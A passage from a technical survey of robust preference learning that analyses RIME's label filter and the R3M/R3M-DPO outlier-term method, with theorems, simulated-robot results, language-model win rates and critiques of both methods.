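The theorem is also of little use unless ρ is small. Correct labels have divergences of at most ρ, and flipped labels have divergences of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)). These ranges are separate only if ρ is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which means that the model must already give the preferred clip a probability above 50% in every correctly labelled pair, including near-ties. A label that records a tie has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, the value reached when the model predicts exactly 50%, so a single correct tie removes the gap between the ranges.

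| ρ | Lowest possible divergence of a flipped label | RIME's base threshold, −ln ρ + ρ/2 | Base threshold keeps labels with probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 10% |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 74% |
| 2.35 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 6.9 | 0.001 | 1.52 | 22% |

The base threshold falls until ρ = 2 and then rises, although the true bound keeps falling towards zero. The rise is a side effect of using the approximation outside the range where it is accurate. RIME depends on it in the first round, when ρ is infinite, because the exact bound would reject every label and the approximation keeps them all.

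The theorem requires the worst loss on correct labels, but no one knows which labels are correct. RIME therefore measures ρ on the pairs its own filter has just selected, which can hide the filter's mistakes. If the filter wrongly drops a correct label, that pair no longer counts towards ρ. If it wrongly reverses a correct label, the pair counts as an excellent fit, because a reversed label has a divergence of at most about 0.001 when it enters training. Training on that label then makes the model more confident in its original error. The warm start should reduce such errors at the beginning, but nothing independent of the model checks the filter in later rounds.

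The uncertainty term can also weaken the filter, because flipped labels increase the spread of the divergences. Suppose 30% of the stored labels are flipped and the model assigns 90% probability to the true label of every pair. Correct labels then have a divergence of 0.11 and flipped ones 2.30, with a standard deviation of about 1.0 across the store. The base threshold is also about 2.30. Adding the uncertainty term, even at its minimum weight, raises the threshold to 3.3, so the filter keeps every flipped label. In the next round, ρ is 2.30, the base threshold drops to 0.32, and the full threshold of about 1.3 rejects them all. If the model's predictions stayed fixed, the filter would alternate between keeping and rejecting every flipped label. Real predictions vary more from pair to pair, and Cheng and colleagues report that the thresholds stabilize.

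Those final thresholds were 0.972 on a walking task and 0.711 on a button-pressing task, so the filter kept only labels with a predicted probability above 38% and 49%, respectively. RIME therefore ends up close to training only on labels that agree with the reward model. This works well if every contrary label is an error. But if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward difference is 0.5, about 38% of their labels will favour the lower-reward clip without any mistake. Once the reward model for the walking task predicts a difference slightly above 0.5, the filter drops all of those labels, and training on the rest pushes the prediction towards certainty. The same would happen to the labels of a sincere minority of 20%.

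### Results on simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks. In three, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a simulated body has to walk or run. The other three, from the Meta-world benchmark, use a robot arm. The labels came from B-Pref's Mistake teacher, at five flip rates of up to 30%. The results below are averages over ten runs at each rate. Walking and running tasks are scored by total reward, and arm tasks by the percentage of successful attempts.

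| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50% | 86% |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 42% |

RIME roughly doubled PEBBLE's score on Quadruped and did far better on two of the arm tasks, but it made no difference on Cheetah. Results also varied widely: on Hammer, the standard deviation across runs and flip rates was 42 points, as large as the average. Three other variants of PEBBLE, designed mainly to learn from fewer labels or to improve how the agent learns from them, all scored below PEBBLE itself on every task. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pursuing label efficiency makes algorithms depend too much on label quality.

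These averages come from experiments that used more labels at higher noise levels. Hammer agents received 20,000 labels at flip rates below 20%, but 80,000 at 30%. Both algorithms received the same number, so the comparison is fair, but the averages don't show how quickly performance falls when labels are limited. A separate test kept the number of labels fixed, with five runs per setting.

| Task and number of labels | RIME at 10%, 20% and 30% flips | PEBBLE at 10%, 20% and 30% flips |
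|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 909, 806, 493 | 749, 490, 230 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 484, 400, 117 | 292, 171, 125 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 99.9%, 92.2%, 38.8% | 93.1%, 21.6%, 17.8% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 46.5%, 41.2%, 1.8% | 36.6%, 20.0%, 15.7% |

RIME is clearly better than PEBBLE at a 20% flip rate, but at 30% it scores slightly below PEBBLE on Quadruped and almost never succeeds on Hammer, where PEBBLE still succeeds 16% of the time. With few labels and many flips, the reward model may be too inaccurate to judge labels, and filtering with it can be worse than not filtering. More labels help a lot. Doubling them at a 30% flip rate raised RIME's score from 493 to 741 on Walker and from 117 to 301 on Quadruped. On Hammer, RIME succeeded 58.5% of the time with the full 80,000 labels.

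More labels don't restore RIME's performance at much higher flip rates. On Walker with 1,000 labels, RIME scored 498 at a 40% flip rate and 164 at 45%. With 10,000 labels, it scored only 313 at 45%, compared with 217 at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

The tests with other simulated annotators give limited evidence about the filter. RIME was best on Walker with the short-sighted Myopic teacher, scoring 952 against PEBBLE's 763. But it also led by 959 to 877 with the perfect Oracle teacher, where there was nothing to filter. The warm start could explain some or all of both leads. Cheng and colleagues did not report results for Stoc, the teacher with Bradley–Terry randomness.

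### Which parts of RIME matter

Cheng and colleagues removed parts of RIME to see how much each contributed. These are the results at a 30% flip rate.

| Version | Walker | Button Press |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% |
| Warm start only | 483 | 26% |
| Both thresholds, no warm start | 457 | 65% |
| Warm start and upper threshold | 492 | 35% |
| Warm start and lower threshold | 693 | 51% |
| Full RIME | 741 | 80% |

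On Walker, the warm start and the filter each added little alone but over 300 points together. At a 10% flip rate, the filter without a warm start scored 688, below PEBBLE's 749. This fits the worry about self-confirming errors, since a filter based on a poor initial model can remove the labels that would have corrected it. On Button Press, which had 20 times as many labels, the filter helped a lot without the warm start. Reversing labels added 48 points on Walker and 29 percentage points on Button Press, so reversal did more good than harm in these tests.

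The moving threshold also matters. On Walker, fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 1.3 gave scores from 98 to 468, compared with RIME's 741. RIME's threshold ended at 0.972, but fixing it at 0.9 or 1.1 from the start gave 256 and 468 respectively. The filter seems to need to be lenient early in training, until the model's predictions are good enough to use for judging labels. Performance is sensitive to the schedule for β_t, which controls this lenient period.

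Cheng and colleagues also compared RIME with methods from ordinary classification, again at a 30% flip rate. Adaptive denoising training (ADT) drops the labels with the highest loss, and the share it drops grows during training. Mean absolute error and t-CE are loss functions that limit the effect of labels to which the model assigns very low probability. Label smoothing makes each label slightly less certain.

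| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| With mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| With t-CE | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| With ADT | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

RIME had the highest average on every task, but its lead over ADT on Quadruped is tiny compared with the variation between runs. The comparison also mixes the effect of RIME's thresholds with that of its warm start, because Cheng and colleagues added the rival methods to PEBBLE, which has no warm start. Without the warm start, RIME's thresholds scored 457 on Walker and 65% on Button Press, both below ADT. ADT had its own advantage, since it could drop at most 30% of labels, exactly the flip rate. Even so, these results don't show that RIME's thresholds select labels better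 than dropping those with the highest loss.

### Backflips from student labels

In one experiment with human labellers, five students with no background in robotics compared clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They were told only that it should learn to do backflips. RIME and PEBBLE ran at the same time, and each student saw a shuffled mix of clips from both without knowing which algorithm had produced them. Each run used 100 labels, which took about five minutes of labelling time. RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE and learned to do several backflips in a row.

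Cheng and colleagues put the students' error rate at nearly 40%, but this measures how often the students disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. Some of those labels may have been close calls, or reflected a different idea of a good backflip. RIME's success also suggests this, since it would be surprising if 100 labels with 40% random errors were enough to teach a backflip. On Cheetah, the researchers classed RIME's performance as a failure when 40% of the labels were randomly flipped, even with 10,000 labels. Hopper is a different robot with a different task, though, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

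### An independent retest

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran RIME and PEBBLE on the same six tasks, with five runs per setting. They tested random flips and several kinds of noise that depend on the clips. One kind, margin-dependent noise, flips the labels of the pairs that the current reward model scores most nearly equal. The table shows total rewards at a 30% flip rate. The arm tasks use a different scale from the walking and running tasks.

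| Task | Random flips: RIME | Random flips: PEBBLE | Flips on close pairs: RIME | Flips on close pairs: PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 535 | 498 | 280 |
| Cheetah | 473 | 466 | 182 | 322 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 130 | 195 | 146 |
| Sweep Into | 1,718 | 115 | 1,618 | 78 |
| Hammer | 2,391 | 437 | 860 | 878 |
| Button Press | 2,782 | 259 | 865 | 518 |

In the retest with random flips, RIME again had a large advantage on Quadruped and the arm tasks and none on Cheetah, but it did not lead on Walker. Cheng and colleagues had reported Walker scores of 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE with the same flip rate and number of labels. RIME scored less than half its original figure in the retest, though the runs varied too much to show that PEBBLE was better.

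Moving the flipped labels to close pairs doubles PEBBLE's score on Hammer and Button Press, as one would expect if mistakes on near-ties do less harm, but cuts RIME's score by about two thirds. This is probably because flipped labels on near-ties have divergences of about 0.69, so they often pass RIME's filter. RIME then drops labels that contradict what it learned from those flipped labels, while PEBBLE continues to train on everything. The noise is harsher than real indecision, though, because Li and colleagues flipped every label in the closest group, whereas an annotator who guessed would be right half the time.

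Li and colleagues also designed noise to get past RIME, by flipping the labels whose false version had the lowest divergence. On Cheetah at a 40% flip rate, this reduced RIME's score from 309 to 26. On Walker it did less damage than random flips at every rate, which they found surprising. In a wider comparison, RIME failed to beat all three algorithms without a filter in 94% of the settings on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

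AI models tend to make labeling errors on close calls. Li and colleagues asked a small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to label pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. About 46% of its labels were wrong, but mostly on pairs of similar pictures, and the agent still learned reasonably well. When labels were flipped at random at the same rate, the agent failed completely. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the errors do, or whether a filter can find them.

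Knowing which pairs are most likely to be mislabeled can improve RIME's performance. On Walker, with errors concentrated on similar clips, one variant removed the most similar pairs before training. It consistently beat ordinary RIME when the share removed equaled the true flip rate. At flip rates of 30% and 40%, even removing half the labels helped. The RIME paper notes that knowing the type of error in advance is a strict assumption.

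### Later methods for simulated control

Letting a different model choose the labels can reduce self-confirming errors. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models, each of which selects the 60% of labels in a batch that it fits best and passes them to another model for training. The three start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they should make somewhat different mistakes. On Hammer with 40% of labels flipped, this did better than training each model on its own selection, although training on its own selection still beat PEBBLE. About 80% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. If the models kept 60 of every 100 labels, they kept roughly 48 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 flipped ones.

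TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations, which account for much of its success. At a 40% flip rate on Button Press, exchanging labels between models gave a success rate of about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. The full method also beat a version of RIME given the same demonstrations. But TREND keeps 60% of labels, which happens to be ideal when 40% are flipped. At a 20% flip rate, the same setting discards at least a quarter of the correct labels. Huang and colleagues note that the share kept should ideally match the proportion of correct labels, which a developer would have to estimate.

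*Preference VLM* (2025) uses RIME's thresholds to decide when to ask a person. A vision-language model provides the initial labels. The algorithm keeps those below the lower threshold, reverses those above the upper one, and sends a random sample from the middle to human annotators. The human labels add information where the existing predictions are least helpful. However, people may find the same comparisons difficult, and nobody checks the labels that the algorithm reverses.

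Other researchers have tried to avoid filters. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) objects that methods such as RIME need prior knowledge of correct preferences or extra training. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, apply that paper's alternative to diffusion policies, which produce a robot's actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. They treat each label as a constraint that rules out every policy that would rank the pair the other way. A wrong label would rule out the true policy, so their method rules out policies more cautiously. They report strong performance with up to 30% of labels corrupted and no assumption about how the errors arise. But the constraints come from a limiting case of Bradley–Terry in which the better option always wins, so the method, like RIME, can't distinguish an honest label for a slightly worse option from an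 error.

Giving the system useful knowledge before training on any labels, as RIME's warm start does, can also help. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) first learns a general representation of behaviour without any reward, then adapts it to preferences. On a set of walking tasks, the method's performance stayed largely stable as noise increased and dropped noticeably only when the noise ratio reached 0.2.

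Several methods from 2026 address disagreement between people. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) argues that a single reward model has to average incompatible preferences, and replaces it with several specialised networks, combined by a routing mechanism according to the clip. But if the routing doesn't depend on who is judging, two people with opposite tastes will still get the same prediction for the same pair. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates users who each care about different aspects of movement. It also gives each label one of five B-Pref noise types, including the Bradley–Terry randomness missing from RIME's tests, and alters 16% or 28% of the labels in total. The resulting dataset mixes close calls, mistakes and differences in taste, which is closer to what a real filter would have to handle.

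Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues argue that filtering out unreliable sources fails when annotators are consistently wrong. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a shared reward together with a trust parameter for each annotator. Someone who always chooses the worse clip is as informative as a perfect judge if the algorithm knows to reverse their answers. But a person with sincerely opposite tastes would produce the same labels, and reversing those would count that person as agreeing with the majority.

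## R3M and R3M-DPO: treating wrong labels as rare outliers

A filter such as RIME chooses which labels to train on. R3M, short for Robust Reward Modeling for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), keeps every label but gives each pair an extra number that can account for a label that doesn't fit the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2024, with one version for reward models and another, R3M-DPO, for DPO. They assume that wrong labels are rare exceptions in otherwise sound data. The extra number limits how much any one label can influence the model. This reduces the damage from wrong labels but also makes the model overconfident when people honestly disagree.

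### An extra number for each pair

R3M adds an outlier term δ to the Bradley–Terry model, so the probability of the recorded label becomes σ(m + δ), where m is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. With δ = 0, this is plain Bradley–Terry. If the reward model scores the chosen response 3 below the rejected one, plain Bradley–Terry gives that label a 5% probability, but δ = 4 raises it to 73%. The label then has less effect on the reward model's scores during training.

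If outlier terms were free, they could explain every label and the model would not need to learn a reward at all. R3M therefore charges for them. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

An ℓ1 penalty is proportional to the absolute size of the outlier terms. It tends to set many of them to exactly zero, which suits the assumption that most labels are correct. A larger λ penalizes outlier terms more heavily, so fewer pairs get a nonzero one.

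Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the reward model fixed and set δ to the value that minimises the pair's loss.
2. Hold δ fixed and take a gradient step on the reward model.

The first step has an exact solution. Raising δ slightly reduces the first part of the loss at a rate of σ(−(m + δ)) and increases the penalty at a rate of λ. The two rates are equal when m + δ = ln(1/λ − 1). If m is already above that value, raising δ costs more than it saves, so the best δ is 0. A negative δ would make the label less likely and incur a penalty too, so it never helps. The solution is therefore

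δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − m, 0).

R3M-DPO uses the same formula with the DPO margin. Either way, the extra computation is negligible.

### A cap on the pull

With the outlier term included, a pair's pull is σ(−(m + δ)). If δ is 0, this is the ordinary pull, σ(−m). If δ is positive, then m + δ equals ln(1/λ − 1) and the pull is exactly λ. Both cases fit in one formula:

pull = min(σ(−m), λ).

Because δ depends only on the current margin, R3M doesn't need to store it between updates. The method is equivalent to training with a modified loss, which matches the usual logistic loss when the margin m is above ln(1/λ − 1) and is a straight line of slope −λ below that. With λ = 0.3, the threshold is 0.85.

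| Margin m | Outlier term δ | Pull under DPO | Pull under R3M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.85 | 0.982 | 0.300 |
| −2 | 2.85 | 0.881 | 0.300 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

A flipped pair at m = −2 has a gradient weight of 0.3 under R3M-DPO, compared with 0.881 under DPO. If 10% of labels are flipped and the better response scores 2 higher in every pair, the flipped pairs supply about 22% of the total gradient weight, down from 45% under DPO.

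Under the cap, a flipped label keeps an influence of λ however extreme it becomes, whereas under a redescending loss its influence would fade to zero. The ordinary logistic loss already caps influence at 1, so setting λ = 0.3 weakens even the most extreme label by a factor of only 3.3.

Calling a pair with a positive δ an "outlier" also overstates the evidence that its label is wrong. A positive δ means only that the model gives the label a probability below 1 − λ, which is 70% in this example. Every pair has a positive δ at m = 0, where a DPO run normally starts. Like RIME's filter, R3M misses a flipped label that the model has memorised, because δ returns to 0.

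### Honest disagreement becomes overconfidence

Suppose there are no wrong labels, and 90% of people sincerely prefer A to B. The correct margin is ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Under R3M with λ = 0.3, labels for A push the margin up with strength 0.9 · σ(−m), and labels for B push it down with strength 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.03. These balance when σ(−m) ≈ 0.033, so m = ln 29 ≈ 3.37, and the model predicts that people prefer A 97% of the time instead of 90%. A DPO model with β = 1 that started out equally likely to give either response would end up producing A 29 times as often as B instead of 9 times.

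If everyone prefers A and 10% of the labels are flipped, the data look the same and the margin is again 3.37. Here R3M is closer to the truth than DPO, because no finite margin is large enough for a unanimous preference. But R3M cannot distinguish flipped labels from real disagreement, so it treats the contrary labels as partly errors in both cases, which does harm when the disagreement is real.

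More generally, if a majority share p of labels favours A, R3M predicts that A wins with probability 1 − λ(1 − p)/p. When λ is above one half, this formula applies only to majorities larger than λ, and R3M learns smaller majorities correctly.

| True preference for A | R3M's prediction, λ = 0.3 | R3M's prediction, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 71% | 51% |
| 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 75% | 90% | 75% |
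| 90% | 97% | 92% |
| 98% | 99.4% | 98.5% |

With λ = 0.3, the distortion is worst when opinion is almost evenly split, where a 51% majority becomes 71%. If the split is exactly even, the pushes in the two directions cancel at every margin from −0.85 to 0.85, so the data don't determine the model's preference within that range. A larger λ avoids most of this but protects less against wrong labels.

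No single λ corrects for random flips either. For pairs with true reward differences of 1, 2.2 and 4, and 10% of the Bradley–Terry labels flipped, ordinary training learns differences of 0.78, 1.5 and 2.0. Setting λ to 0.456 restores the middle difference to 2.2, but the smallest becomes 1.3 and the largest only 2.8, because λ caps each comparison's pull on the learned reward and random flips require a different correction.

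### The same idea in older statistics

Statisticians were using outlier terms long before R3M. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) added the same ℓ1-penalised term to logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes. When 30% of one class had flipped labels in a simulation with ten features, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 84.2%. With clean labels, the outlier terms made almost no difference. In a dataset of 62 tissue samples, biologists suspected that nine were mislabelled. The method flagged seven samples, all among those nine.

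Tibshirani also found that the method helped less when mislabelled examples clustered near the boundary between the classes. Ordinary logistic regression already tolerates contrary labels there, so a cap adds little. The method also helped less when a rule-based program produced the labels, probably because the program repeated the same mistake on similar examples. Both patterns occur in preference data, as errors on close comparisons and as consistent biases.

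Choosing λ was difficult too. In the experiment with program-generated labels, the usual procedure of testing on held-out data selected a λ so large that nearly every outlier term was zero. Tibshirani instead chose λ so that the share of nonzero terms roughly matched the known error rate, but developers of language models rarely know that rate.

*Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) proves that in linear regression, where the model predicts a number, ℓ1-penalised outlier terms are equivalent to Huber's loss, an older method that also caps the influence of large errors. The paper concludes that this method isn't robust. On an artificial dataset of 75 points containing ten outliers, it missed all ten and flagged four good points. Changing the penalty did not help, because the outliers had pulled the fitted line so far towards themselves that they looked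 normal and good points looked wrong. A different rule, which leaves small errors alone and absorbs large ones completely, identified exactly the ten outliers.

This result doesn't transfer directly to preferences, because squared error in linear regression has no cap, while the logistic loss does. But a group of wrong labels on one unusual kind of response could escape detection in the same way. For example, if annotators consistently prefer confident errors on medical questions, and few other pairs cover such questions, the reward model can learn to fit their labels. R3M would then give those labels no outlier term and might treat the correct ones as outliers.

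Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) had already applied the idea to comparisons in *Robust Statistical Ranking*. They used it to find bad judgements in crowdsourced rankings, and proved that it can detect outliers consistently under certain conditions. A later paper, *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (2017), argues that the resulting scores are always biased. Both papers fit scores by least squares instead of the logistic loss, but R3M has a similar bias, as the margin of 3.37 shows.

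### What Theorem 4.4 covers

Bukharin and colleagues support R3M with a theorem about how accurately it recovers the true reward. Its assumptions are as follows.

- Each comparison involves a single decision, with one prompt and two responses, instead of a sequence of actions.
- There are |S| possible prompts and |A| possible responses, and the reward is a table with a separate entry for each combination.
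- The true rewards add up to zero, and their squares add up to at most a constant B. The fitted rewards must meet the same limits.
- At most s of the n pairs have a nonzero true outlier term, and none of these terms exceeds a constant C in size.
- The estimator minimises the penalised loss exactly, with a penalty of 1/n in a version of the loss averaged over all pairs.

Under these conditions, with overwhelming probability,

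(mean squared error in reward differences) + (mean squared error in outlier terms) ≤ 4K² · (4s + C₀|S||A|) / n,

where K = 2 + e^(√(2B) + C) + e^(−√(2B) − C) and C₀ is a universal constant. Both averages are over the pairs in the dataset, so the bound says nothing about comparisons that the data don't cover.

The error bound therefore scales as (s + |S||A|)/n. With clean labels, the known bound is of order |S||A|/n, so a small number of corrupted labels doesn't change the rate. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that a reward learned from corrupted data can be as accurate as one learned from clean data.

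This requires the number of corrupted labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. If the number stays at 100 as the dataset grows, the corrupted labels' contribution to the bound goes to zero. If 10% of labels are corrupted, 4s/n stays at 0.4 and the bound never falls below 1.6K². The constant rate is the more realistic case, because a project that doubles in size with the same annotators and instructions will probably have about twice as many wrong labels.

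The constants are also large. Suppose reward differences and outlier terms can't exceed 2 in absolute value, so that √(2B) = C = 2. Then K is about 57, and corrupting 1% of the labels adds about 513 to the bound. But the squared error in a reward difference can't exceed 16, since the true and fitted differences both lie between −2 and 2. In this example, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in 3,200 is corrupted. Bounds of this kind are often loose, so the actual error may still be small.

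The tabular setting fits language data poorly because most prompts appear only once. With one comparison per prompt, n equals |S|, so |S||A|/n is at least 2 no matter how much data there is. Bukharin and colleagues say the result extends to rewards that are linear in fixed features, where the number of features would replace |S||A|, and to smooth rewards approximated by neural networks.

The theorem limits the outlier terms to C, so it covers only some kinds of corruption. An error that reverses the annotator's choice is equivalent to an outlier term of −2d, where d is the true reward difference, which the theorem covers if C is large enough. Modeling an attacker who dictates the label outright would require an infinite outlier term, which the theorem excludes.

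### With the theorem's penalty, R3M is ordinary training

The choice of penalty undermines the theorem as an argument for R3M. The theorem concerns the averaged loss

−(1/n) Σ log σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) + Λ Σ |δᵢ|,

where each sum runs over all n pairs. The penalty is written Λ here because it multiplies the outlier terms outside the average, unlike the λ in the loss for a single pair. The two are related by λ = nΛ. Theorem 4.4 sets Λ = 1/n. We can then find the best outlier terms in four steps.

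1. Raising δᵢ slightly reduces the first sum at a rate of (1/n) · σ(−(mᵢ + δᵢ)). Since σ is always below 1, this rate is strictly less than 1/n.
2. Raising δᵢ above zero increases the penalty at a rate of exactly 1/n.
3. A positive δᵢ therefore always costs more than it saves. A negative δᵢ increases both parts of the loss. The best value is zero for every pair, whatever the rewards are.
4. With every δᵢ at zero, only the ordinary logistic loss remains.

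The estimator in the theorem is therefore plain maximum likelihood with bounded rewards. The single-pair version is a quicker way to see this. If Λ = 1/n, then λ = 1, which caps the pull at 1. The ordinary pull never reaches 1, so the cap has no effect. The proof by Bukharin and colleagues already contains most of the first step, since one of its lemmas shows that the rate is at most 1/n and uses this bound to justify the penalty.

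Because rewards and outlier terms are bounded, the proof would also work with a penalty just under 1/n, Λ = σ(√(2B) + C)/n. But every outlier term would still be zero, because a term becomes positive under this penalty only when the margin is below −(√(2B) + C), and the bound on rewards keeps every margin at or above −√(2B).

This does not make the theorem false. But if a few corrupted labels barely reduce the learned reward's accuracy, the same is true of ordinary training, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer R3M.

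The theorem also does not support the abstract's claim that R3M can "identify outliers". The bound includes the error in the outlier terms, but an estimator that sets them all to zero has a mean squared error of at most sC²/n. That is small whenever corrupted labels are rare, even though the estimator identifies none of them.

Bukharin and colleagues ran their experiments with λ between 0.1 and 0.9. These values limit each comparison's influence, but they are outside the range the theorem covers. The paper uses the same symbol for λ and Λ, so it is easy to miss that the theorem doesn't apply to the experiments.

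It would be hard to prove a similar theorem for a fixed λ below 1. Even with unlimited clean data, R3M exaggerates every majority larger than λ, or every majority if λ is at most one half. It learns all the preferences correctly only if λ is at least as large as the strongest majority. In that case, the cap doesn't apply to any label once the model has found the true reward, so R3M behaves like the ordinary loss.

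### Results on simulated robots

The case for R3M therefore rests on experiments. Bukharin and colleagues compared R3M with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on three simulated PyBullet robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. They tested three levels each of Bradley–Terry randomness, short-sighted labels and flips on the clearest pairs, with ten runs per setting. Scores are average returns as a share of the return of an agent trained on the true reward. The table gives some of the results, with standard deviations across runs.

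| Noise | Task | Ordinary loss | R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, τ = 3 | HalfCheetah | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 0.89 ± 0.12 |
| Bradley–Terry, τ = 3 | Ant | 0.53 ± 0.27 | 0.66 ± 0.23 |
| Bradley–Terry, τ = 2 | Hopper | 0.41 ± 0.23 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
| Short-sighted, γ = 0.3 | HalfCheetah | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.11 |
| Short-sighted, γ = 0.5 | Ant | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| Short-sighted, γ = 0.7 | Hopper | 0.16 ± 0.24 | 0.38 ± 0.33 |
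| 6.25% flips on clearest pairs | HalfCheetah | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.07 |
| 25% flips on clearest pairs | HalfCheetah | 0.09 ± 0.25 | 0.21 ± 0.29 |
| 25% flips on clearest pairs | Ant | 0.21 ± 0.12 | 0.26 ± 0.11 |
| 25% flips on clearest pairs | Hopper | 0.08 ± 0.15 | 0.16 ± 0.13 |

R3M had the higher average in 26 of the 27 settings, all except HalfCheetah with 6.25% of labels flipped. But most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

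Tuning may also explain part of the lead. Bukharin and colleagues chose the settings of both methods by the return of the resulting policy, but R3M had nine values of λ to try on top of the shared settings, so it had nine times as many combinations. If every combination were equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, the best average out of 81 combinations would still be about 0.06 higher than the best out of 9 by chance. If the reported scores come from the same runs as the tuning, gaps of 0.02 to 0.08 are weak evidence, although the gap of 0.24 on Hopper is harder to explain this way.

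The results don't fit the idea of rare outliers very well. R3M's largest gain in the table came with Bradley–Terry randomness, which the ordinary loss already models correctly and which affects many pairs instead of a few. Flips on the clearest pairs should have suited R3M best, but at a 25% flip rate both methods failed on all three robots. Those flips were also systematic, so a reward model can learn them as a pattern instead of treating them as exceptions.

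The best values of λ, which Bukharin and colleagues list in an earlier version of the paper, also suggest that the benefit comes from the cap and not from detecting outliers. In 15 of the 27 settings the best λ was below 0.5, so even a pair that the model scored as a tie had a positive outlier term. In seven it was 0.1, which gives a positive outlier term to every label with a predicted probability below 90%. A term that applies to so many pairs is hardly picking out rare errors. It makes the pull nearly constant across pairs, which may be a better way to train these reward models on noisy data.

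Bukharin and colleagues also found that, under all three kinds of noise, pairs with a positive outlier term were much more likely to be mislabelled than the rest. But a positive outlier term only means that the label has a low probability under the reward model. Low-probability labels would also be wrong more often under any other reward model that is better than chance, including one trained with the ordinary loss. A fairer test would compare the pairs R3M flags with the same number of pairs whose labels have the lowest probability under an ordinary model.

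### Results on language models

For the text experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-2 7B language model on two human preference datasets: one of Reddit post summaries, and Anthropic-HH, which has over 170,000 dialogues. They trained a model with each method for one epoch. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared each trained model's responses to 800 test prompts with those of the model before preference training. It judged each pair in both orders, and a response counted as a win only if it was preferred both times.

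| Method | Dialogue win rate | Summarization win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.2% ± 3.9 | 60.0% ± 1.0 |
| R3M-DPO | 63.5% ± 3.2 | 62.3% ± 0.2 |
| Data filtering | 53.3% ± 0.7 | 63.2% ± 0.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 62.6% ± 1.5 | 59.5% ± 0.5 |
| IPO | 53.6% ± 2.0 | 51.9% ± 1.6 |

R3M-DPO beat DPO by 6.3 points on dialogue and 2.3 on summarization, though the dialogue intervals overlap. According to the results table, the intervals cover three random seeds, but according to the checklist at the end of the paper, the language tasks used only one. Between the earlier and final versions of the paper, DPO's win rate on summarization rose from 57.7% to 60.0% while R3M-DPO's barely changed, so R3M-DPO's lead fell from 4.4 points to 2.3. The earlier version also includes DPO with dropout, a standard defence against overfitting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. This reached 61.9%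 on dialogue, only 2.3 points below R3M-DPO.

Simple data filtering did slightly better than R3M-DPO on summarization. This baseline trains a DPO model, drops the pairs whose margin is below a threshold, and trains a second model on the rest. But it takes twice as much computation as R3M-DPO and did worse than plain DPO on dialogue, so R3M-DPO was more dependable.

SLiC-HF almost matched R3M-DPO on dialogue, even though it has no outlier terms. Its hinge loss gives every pair the same pull until the margin reaches a set value and none after that, so it too stops badly misfitted labels from pulling harder than others. On summarization, however, it did no better than DPO, so capping the pull can't by itself explain all the results.

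In these experiments λ was between 0.65 and 0.85, a much gentler setting than in most of the robot tests. A flipped pair at m = −2 has a pull of 0.881 under DPO and 0.75 under R3M-DPO with λ = 0.75. On dialogue, only 1.2% of pairs had a positive outlier term. If that share was typical of the whole training run, the cap lowered the average pull by at most 0.003, compared with an average of 0.5 at the start. Such a small change seems unlikely to have raised the win rate by six points. Chance differences between runs or the extra setting to tune seem at least as likely to explain much of the gain.

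Bukharin and colleagues also flipped 10% and 20% of the training labels at random. At both rates, R3M-DPO had a higher winning score (1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses) than DPO on both summarization and dialogue. On summarization, its advantage was larger with the added flips than without them, as one would hope from a robust method. On dialogue, the plotted scores all lie between roughly 1.49 and 1.54, so the test shows little about robustness because even a 20% flip rate did little harm to either method.

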